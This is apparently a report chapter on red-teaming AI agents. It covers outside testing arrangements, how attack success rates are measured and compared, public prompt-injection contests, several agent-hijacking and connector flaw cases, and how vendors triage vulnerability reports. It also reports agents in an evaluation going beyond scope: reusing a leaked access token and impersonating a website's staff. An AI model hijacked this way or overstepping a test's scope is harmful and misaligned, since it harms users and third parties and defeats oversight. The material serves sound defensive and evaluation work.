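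Testers with only an ordinary login see what an attacker would see, but they can't tell why an attack failed. The model may have ignored the planted text, or it may have followed it and requested a tool call that the harness blocked. The vendor needs to know if the harness blocked it, because a single mistake in the harness would then let the attack through. Logs of every tool call show which happened, so testers should have them, along with the agent's standing instructions and a list of the credentials it can reach.

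Some testers also switch defences off one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in this way in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It found failures that would have been much harder to find without this access. Testing this way is more efficient, but testers have to repeat any attack they find with every defence on before anyone can say how dangerous it is.

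The testers attack a copy of the agent that has the real harness, permissions and connectors but invented customers and a payment account that moves no money. The invented data makes leaks easy to recognise. If a customer's phone number that exists nowhere else turns up in an outgoing email, it must have come from the copy's database. The copy needs to match the real agent closely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of a long session, so an attack that takes many steps could fail in a simplified copy and work on the real agent.

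The vendor and the testers then set a budget of days, attempts and computing power. OpenAI cites a UK AISI hacking evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A report of "no successful attacks" therefore means little unless readers know the testers' budget. That budget should be close to what a real attacker could use. For example, an attacker could easily make a few hundred attempts against an agent that answers public email.

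Testers also need rules for when to stop, because a test can affect people who never agreed to it. The UK AISI hacking evaluation mentioned earlier, in which Mythos 5 misused the internet access that testers had given it, began on 25 July 2026 and also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack but didn't specify how they could use the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events that went beyond the test's scope. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Monitoring showed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

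Epoch AI, in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), described three similar spillovers in October, in which agents from an outside evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. A red team attacking a shop's email agent can do less damage, but red teams now use agents as attackers too, so the same precautions apply. At the shop, testing should stop if traffic goes to an address outside the agreed list, a real customer's details appear or real money moves. Someone at each company needs the authority to shut the test down at any hour.

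The testers' report should let the vendor repeat each attack, so it should give the point of entry, the steps, the access the attacker had, the harm, and how many of the total attempts succeeded. OpenAI also asks evaluators to record the model, its settings, the tools, the harness, the safeguards and the budget. The report should also include failed attacks, because they show which routes the testers covered.

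After the vendor fixes the flaws, the same testers retry the original attacks and variants of them. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company must track the findings, rank them, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems, and that red teaming without this is "merely a performative exercise". OpenAI and UK AISI repeated this cycle, meeting about once a week until August 2025. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before they succeeded.

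### What a test of the model alone misses

The simplest way to red team an AI product is to send the model hostile prompts and judge its answers. Majumdar and colleagues say most of the effort goes into this, and they think testers neglect the larger systems in which models work. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge makes a similar complaint about what companies publish. In the university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, he argues that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. When testers attack the model alone, they have no credentials to steal or sessions to take over, so the worst result they can produce is a bad answer.

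An attack on ChatGPT Agent is the best-documented example of what such a test would miss. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses a computer on OpenAI's servers to visit websites and do tasks for its user. CAISI, the US government centre whose attack competition was described earlier, worked with OpenAI to test the product in July 2025. CAISI's team included specialists in conventional cyber security and in AI agents. The team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product.

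CAISI found two new conventional software vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with help from the agent itself. At first the team thought the product's other security measures would prevent attackers from exploiting them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that takes over an agent's actions. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

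Two separate teams might well have missed this. A software tester would have filed two bugs that no attacker could exploit, and a model tester would have shown that planted text could make the agent misbehave inside an isolated computer. Each could reasonably have rated the problem minor.

This account comes from OpenAI, which doesn't say how many attempts the 50% is based on or mention a retest by CAISI. The speed of the repair is also little evidence of how quickly flaws in a model's learned behaviour could be fixed. OpenAI presumably corrected the conventional software, since retraining a model in a day is hardly possible. It could do this for every user at once because the product runs on its own servers.

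More flaws of this mixed kind became public in 2026, including one in the tool that companies use to build ChatGPT Workspace Agents. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the security firm Zenity found that a deceptive link could make the tool create a new agent inside the victim's company, with instructions written by the attacker. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one outside service, such as Gmail. The new agent inherited that connection without a new consent screen and could take further orders from the attacker by email. The underlying weakness was cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a link makes someone's browser send a request they never intended. Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

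A missing permission check can have the same effect. The security firm Varonis studied Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service chatbots. An attacker who had compromised one chatbot could read its conversations, impersonate it and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same project, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis blamed a single overlooked permission and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Google knew of no compromised customers. The repair took much longer than OpenAI's. SecurityWeek dates the report to November 2025, the first patch to April 2026 and the complete fix to June, so customers who assumed the first patch had fully fixed the flaw would have been wrong for about two months.

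In a third case, the security firm Manifold found that other browser extensions could trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant waited for the user to click but never checked that a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The task was legitimate and Claude had every reason to think the user wanted it, so a more suspicious model would not have helped much.

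All three findings came from security companies that apparently hadn't been hired by the vendor. The companies had no reason to go easy on the product, but they stood to gain from a dramatic result. Such findings also can't show how often agents have flaws like these, because news outlets rarely report on agents that withstand attacks.

### What makes a test independent

A tester from another company may still lack independence. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the legitimacy of outside evaluations to their freedom from conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, describing the usual alternative, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An engagement's independence depends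 largely on who pays, who chooses the scope, who may publish, and whether the vendor can veto the findings.

Vendors usually pay their outside testers. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors money or credit for using its models, which some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but a firm that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first members. Testers would then depend less on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry, since the forum is an association of those same developers.

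Who controls the scope of a test can matter more than who pays for it. A vendor that's nervous about its payment connector can leave it out of scope, and even an honest tester's report won't cover it. To prevent this, the vendor can show the testers the whole threat model and let them add attack routes to the scope. The report should also list whatever the vendor excluded.

Vendors keep the most control over publication. Unlike most companies, OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements. One excerpt requires assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treats anything they discover using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another lifts confidentiality from the results of non-commercial research on publicly available versions. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and the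 evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after this review. But OpenAI can also refuse approval, and outsiders can't tell how many reports went unpublished.

A narrower right would protect most of a vendor's legitimate interests. The contract could let the vendor correct errors, remove trade secrets and delay publication until it has fixed the flaws or a set date arrives. The testers could then publish their conclusions even if the vendor disliked them.

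CAISI's test does fairly well by these standards. As a government body, CAISI doesn't need future contracts from OpenAI. However, it took part under a voluntary agreement that depends on the company's goodwill, and the detailed public account of the test comes from OpenAI.

### The dispute over access and confidentiality

Vendors and outside testers disagree about how much access testers should have and what they may disclose. Vendors have good reasons to be cautious, because reports on unfixed flaws and detailed descriptions of safeguards help attackers. A tester who holds a version of a model without safeguards also becomes a target for thieves. By default, OpenAI gives assessors only what it intends to release, and it grants deeper access under strict security when a test requires it. The large developers take a similar position in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third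 Party Assessments* (2025), which presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate".

Testers reply that shallow access produces false comfort, because someone with too little time or too few tools can miss a dangerous flaw. It can also produce false alarms, when testers can't see the control that would have stopped an attack. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report having days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes such problems to the arrangement being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with outside evaluators, but doubts about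 the field's independence remain.

The two sides are closer on secrecy than they appear. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default. But it also accepts withholding sensitive material, such as the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises as selective disclosure. So hardly anyone wants to publish working attacks, and the disagreement is over who decides what to withhold and for how long.

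An agent vendor should keep the details of an unfixed flaw private until the fix is out. It has much less reason to hide that a test took place, who carried it out, which version they attacked, what the vendor excluded, and how many serious findings remain open. Customers need this information to judge the test, and it doesn't help attackers much.

### How much testing vendors document

Few vendors publish even that much. The fullest survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and eight colleagues, who used language models to find 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to be able to act with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in its surroundings and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and either popular or from a major company. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for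 business workflows.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other person checked every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and just four of the responses were substantive.

| What the index looked for | Result among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | No information for 23, documented testing for 3 |
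| Internal safety results | None disclosed for 25 |
| A system card (a published safety and evaluation document) for the agent itself | Available for 4 |
| A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | In place for 18 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, a customer may find plenty of information about the underlying model but almost none about the product built on it.

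These figures cover only published tests, and a vendor may have commissioned excellent tests without releasing the results. The three agents with documented outside testing in the index are Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. ChatGPT Agent isn't among them, although OpenAI had described CAISI's attack on it more than three months before the index's cut-off date of 31 December 2025. The researchers may have overlooked OpenAI's post or applied a stricter standard, but in either case a gap in the index is weak evidence that nobody tested the product.

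An undocumented test is still of little use to customers, who can't tell whether it happened. The index records no outside testing for Perplexity's Comet browser, one of the most autonomous agents it covers, but security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet in 2025. Outsiders will test a popular agent whether or not its vendor arranges it, and the vendor can only influence whether they do so before release. No later edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so its figures may understate what vendors publish now.

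### What a small vendor can afford

Public prices for red teaming an agent are hard to find, but the main costs are skilled people's time, computing, and building a realistic copy of the system. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities, and that a single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. That benchmark was for measuring how dangerous a leading model could be. A small vendor has a cheaper question to answer, such as whether a stranger's email can make its agent change someone else's order.

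France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to start with what matters to a decision, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. A small vendor can apply this by asking what an attacker could do after taking control of the model. It shouldn't pay outsiders to prove that prompt injection sometimes works on its model, because it already has to assume so and proof wouldn't change its decisions. To answer the question about control, testers can skip the model and send tool requests straight to the harness. These tests use almost no computing power and usually give the same result every time, so a few days may be enough to cover every tool. Testers can then spend the rest of the budget on a few complete attacks, from planted text to real effect.

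Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT can automate some of the repetitive work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* examines the tool's abilities and gaps when the target is an agent. Automation is most useful for repeating attacks. The vendor can save those from its first engagement and rerun them itself whenever the model, tools or permissions change, then bring the outside testers back for larger changes. Saved attacks cover only known ideas, so a clean run shows little more than that old problems haven't returned.

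### Who tests an integration from another supplier

An agent vendor may offer dozens of connectors that other companies wrote. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* warns that when model providers, agent builders and deployers are all involved, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". Each company can easily assume that another has done the testing.

Testing can sensibly be divided by what each party can change. The connector's supplier should test the connector's code, its login checks, and whether strangers' text can get into the data the connector returns. The agent vendor should test the connector and the agent together, including what happens if an update makes the connector malicious. The customer should test the permissions it has granted, which the supplier and vendor may not be able to see.

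The agent vendor's share of the testing is the easiest to neglect, because each part can pass its own test. In Zenity's attack, the email connectors worked as their makers intended, and the flaw was in the tool that created agents and attached the connectors to them. The agent vendor is in the best position to test the combination because it decides which integrations to offer and how they attach. It can't test every combination that customers assemble, but it can test the common ones. It can also warn customers or block the connection when a new connector would leave an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

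Testing another company's connector also requires that company's permission, because an agent vendor has no right to authorise attacks on someone else's servers. The vendor can get written consent from the supplier, with a test account and an agreed contact. Alternatively, it can use a stand-in, a small program that imitates the connector, returns whatever hostile content the testers choose and records every call the agent makes. A stand-in is cheap to build and harms nobody, but it can't reveal bugs in the real connector. For those, the vendor depends on the supplier's own tests, and it can require a summary of the results as a condition of listing the connector.

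## What red-team numbers show and what they do not

Red-team results are often summarised as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. If testers send the lamp shop's agent 400 hostile emails and 8 of them change a stranger's order, the rate is 2%. AI developers now publish these rates when they release a model, and buyers are tempted to compare them. But the rates depend heavily on the test conditions, and those published for a single model can range from under 1% to over 60%.

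### The conditions behind a rate

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, which tools the agent could use, which defences were on, and what counted as success.

Readers of red-team results can easily overlook how much the attackers knew. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which attackers could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger who emails the lamp shop would have to find out or guess both.

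A vendor could truthfully quote very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on its tools, its safeguards and the number of attempts allowed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

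The definition of success can double or halve the reported attack rate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About 53% of those also met the other criteria, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. The stricter definition makes sense for studying attacks that users wouldn't notice. But a shop that pays out a false refund loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it, so 16% is closer to the rate the shop needs.

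Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Contest participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%.

### What happens over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

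1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore much less reassuring if the attacker can send a hundred emails for free.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the formula can be badly wrong. One reason is that a published rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario will break 63 of them, when in fact they will break only one.

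Measured results fall between these extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes attacks that tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, with 25 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern on a benchmark of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, far above it.

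An attacker who studies each failure, however, is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a calculation based on first attempts may be too low. A vendor who notices the attempts can end the series early by blocking the account. Since nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, testers should measure success at several attempt budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100, and use the formula only as a rough guide.

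### Two public contests

Much of the public evidence on agents comes from two contests that Gray Swan hosted in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the spring contest. Dziemian and colleagues report on the one held late in the year, which CAISI helped to analyse and wrote about in 2026.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
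| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent did the harm, usually without revealing it |

In the spring contest, participants spent a month attacking agents that had simulated tools, for a share of $171,800. They didn't know which model was behind each agent. Automated judges scored the attacks, and human experts were available for appeals. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified.

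The most useful result for agent vendors is that indirect prompt injections succeeded far more often than direct ones, at 27.1% against 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per user session, which is presumably why they are higher than the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded. The gap still suggests that a vendor who tests only what users type into the agent will miss the more dangerous route.

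The late-2025 contest tested only indirect injection, against agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Every model failed at least once, with failure rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, even though only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer should ask for the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded as well as the success rate per attempt, because a low rate can conceal a few scenarios where attacks work reliably, or many where they work occasionally.

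Buyers can't judge how well a model resists attacks by how capable it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more.

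The contest's organisers tested most models with extended reasoning turned off, and asked vendors to switch off the filters they normally run around a model. Attackers had only one turn to affect the agent, so the contest didn't measure attacks that build up over a conversation. Attackers' attention was uneven, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the results. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, some models would probably have looked safer.

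### Why attacks move from strong models to weak ones

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two that hadn't taken part. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in the spring, and also that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

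Selection explains part of this pattern, since an attack that works on a well-defended model is likely to work on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks also exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks that stop working when models are better trained. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The sample is small, at forty-four attacks, and participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

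Attackers can develop an attack against the toughest model available and then try it on everything else. If a vendor uses a cheaper, weaker model, its tests should therefore include attacks that have beaten stronger models.

For the same reason, buyers need to know where a test set came from. Most of the 2,679 attacks were collected from the less robust models, and only 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. That is a good result, but it mostly shows that attacks that succeed on weaker models rarely work on Opus 4.5. A set collected from the strongest models would be a harder test.

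An attack that has succeeded against a model may also fail when repeated on the same model. Reruns against the Claude and GPT families succeeded at least half the time, but many failed. The organisers could try each attack only once per model, and they acknowledge that this makes individual results unreliable.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a collection of saved attacks that testers run unchanged against each new model. It is repeatable and takes few resources to run. An adaptive attacker studies the target and changes the attack until something works.

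*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on agents that browse the web. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses one standard pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page after each round. In some cases, it also sees the defence's explanation for an objection.

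In CAISI's January 2025 evaluation, attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than existing ones. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent meets hostile text while doing a legitimate task. The target was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on office tasks not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

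That model is now several generations old, so its 81% is not evidence about current products. The lesson about fixed tests has held up better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that, according to Dziemian and colleagues, easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Fixed methods of disguising a harmful request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted after each response. These were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model, so the results may not apply exactly to an agent that reads a hostile email. But they suggest that fixed tests increasingly overstate safety as developers train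 models to resist known attacks.

Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the indirect-injection contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also announces a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses. The bounty's results would better reflect the products customers buy, since most published rates are for a model running in the tester's own harness.

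### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish many of their attack success rates in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two figures for indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so the attack success rate was 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's early-2026 contests, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged across scenarios. The repeated-attempt formula explains only part of the gap, since a 0.21% rate gives about 3% over 15 attempts. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

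Both tests show progress over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figure on the Gray Swan attacks was 27.0%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that on OpenAI's own test, indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time and direct attacks about 0.05%. Indirect attacks therefore still succeeded more often than direct ones, as in the spring 2025 contest, but both rates were much lower.

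One reason to trust the outside test more is that OpenAI also uses automated red teaming like GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra has been trained against similar attacks. People wrote the attacks in the Gray Swan set, but the set has a weakness because they wrote them before Astra's release and could not tailor them to it.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. The company has since replaced that model twice, most recently with Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A buyer should check that a quoted rate was measured on the version on sale.

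The published figures look inconsistent until the conditions are set beside them.

| Model | Published rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Per attempt, people writing new attacks, outside filters off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | Within 100 attempts, benchmark of strong attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | Within 200 attempts, graphical interface, safeguards on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Per attempt, people writing new attacks, outside filters off |
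| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Per attempt, OpenAI's automated attacker |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Within 15 attempts, saved contest attacks, safeguards on |

### What a buyer can conclude from a low rate

A low attack success rate shows that particular attackers, with a certain amount of knowledge and time, rarely succeeded against one version of a system. An attacker will probably need more skill or more attempts to succeed. If the test was a good one, a low rate is also a fair reason to prefer one model over another.

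A red-team success rate doesn't give the probability that the buyer's own agent will suffer a breach. That probability depends on how often anyone attacks the agent, which no laboratory test measures, and on how the agent differs from the one tested. Contest attackers knew more than a stranger would and faced no outside filters, so their success rates may be higher than an ordinary shop would see. The rates may also be too low, because a determined criminal may have more time than the contestants did and can build up an attack over several messages.

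A low attack success rate also doesn't justify removing the controls outside the model. Suppose the shop's agent has a rate of 0.5% and someone sends it 300 hostile emails. By the formula, the chance of at least one success is about 78%. The true figure may well be lower because the attempts aren't independent, but the shop still needs its refund cap and approval step.

The buyer should also ask for separate rates for each kind of harm, because a 0.5% chance of a changed delivery address matters more to the lamp shop than a 5% chance of an odd reply. CAISI's 57% average covered five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing the files would do great damage but succeeded relatively rarely, while running a malicious program would also do damage and often succeeded.

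### When two vendors' rates are comparable

Two vendors' attack success rates are comparable if the testers used the same scenarios, counted attempts and successes in the same way, and gave attackers the same knowledge and budget. Each product should also be tested with the defences that customers receive. If the test set is fixed, the attacks should be identical. Adaptive attackers tailor their attacks to each product, so testers need to match the attackers' skill and effort instead.

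The late-2025 contest comes fairly close for the models it included. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The contest doesn't show which company's finished product was safer, because the vendors' filters were off.

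GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an attack success rate of 8.5%, but this does not mean they are equally vulnerable. Gemini's rate is for a single attempt, while Astra's allows fifteen. The attacks also differ, and Astra had its safeguards on. The rate for indirect attacks fell from 27.1% in spring 2025 to 3.2% in the later contest, but the organisers changed the models, the scenarios, the definition of success and the way they counted attempts, so the fall does not show that agents became eight times safer.

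A shared test can become unfair once some developers have trained on its attacks. After the late-2025 contest, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available models, to help it improve its defences. A developer that trains on those attacks will do better on any test that reuses them, but may be no better at resisting new ones. Vendors should disclose whether they trained on the test set or on similar attacks.

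Most small vendors' agents will never appear in a public contest. A buyer choosing between two of them can still get comparable numbers by hiring one testing firm to attack both, using the same invented customers, forbidden actions and number of days.

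## Which reports vendors accept as vulnerabilities

Vendors also receive reports of flaws from people they didn't hire, such as security researchers and users who get an agent to misbehave. The vendor has to decide whether each report describes a vulnerability, some other flaw, or nothing that needs attention. That decision affects whether engineers start work on a fix and whether the finder gets paid. Most vendors with a written policy on AI flaws accept reports of leaked data and reject reports that a model said something it shouldn't, but they agree less about prompt injection.

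### Triage questions for an agent report

Staff can sort most reports by asking whether they can reproduce the behaviour, which security property it broke, what the attacker gained, and who can fix it.

Reproducing the reported behaviour is often the hardest part of assessing a report. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes this problem at Google, whose bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce what the finder saw, even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as developers retune a model. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens only about once in a hundred tries. An agent vendor can at least check its logs, which can confirm that an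 event happened, such as the refund tool running on the wrong order, even if nobody can reproduce it.

The security properties are the three in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can change it) and availability (the system keeps working). A report that involves none of these may still describe a flaw, but it should go to the people responsible for the model's behaviour.

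Staff judge what an attacker gained by comparing what the attacker could do before and after the attack. Google (2023) excluded from its first criteria for AI reports any harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer is already online. For an agent, the useful comparison is between what the attacker can do through the agent and what the attacker's own access already allows. An employee who can open the whole order database gains nothing by having the agent read out a record from it.

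The answer to the last question determines who fixes the fault, but it shouldn't affect whether the vendor accepts the report. A vendor that closes a report because the fault lies in someone else's connector leaves its customers exposed.

### An insult, a leaked record and a refund

Suppose a shopper talks the lamp shop's agent into insulting them and sends the vendor a screenshot. Staff can probably reproduce this, but no data leaked or changed, and the shopper gained only the insult they asked for. The vendor should pass the report to whoever maintains the standing instructions, and perhaps to the model developer, without treating it as a vulnerability. If a stranger's planted text makes the agent insult a different customer, the vendor should treat that as a vulnerability. It hardly matters whether the message is rude, because the stranger can now send messages in the shop's name, which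 they couldn't do before.

A leaked customer record is an easier case, provided the record is real. Models can invent a convincing name and address, so staff should first compare the reply with the database. They should also check whose record it is, because a shopper who sees their own order has gained nothing. If the record belongs to someone else, the agent has breached confidentiality, and the vendor should accept the report whether the cause was prompt injection or a mix-up between two sessions. The cause determines who must fix the problem. The vendor must fix a harness that lets shoppers look up other people's orders, and the integration supplier must fix a connector that returns too many records. If the shop granted too wide a permission, only the shop can narrow it.

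Whether an unauthorised payment counts as a vulnerability depends mostly on what the attacker gained. A shopper can get a refund by lying to a human clerk about a broken lamp, so an agent that grants a refund for the same lie has given the shopper nothing new. But if hidden text in the shopper's email makes the agent refund someone else's order or exceed the shop's refund limit, the shopper has bypassed a rule that should have stopped them, which is a breach of integrity. Even if an employee at this shop approves every refund, the vendor shouldn't dismiss the report, because its other customers may not have set up that step. The vendor's engineers can make the harness check who placed the order, and customers can lower their refund limits.

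### What 264 vendors have written down

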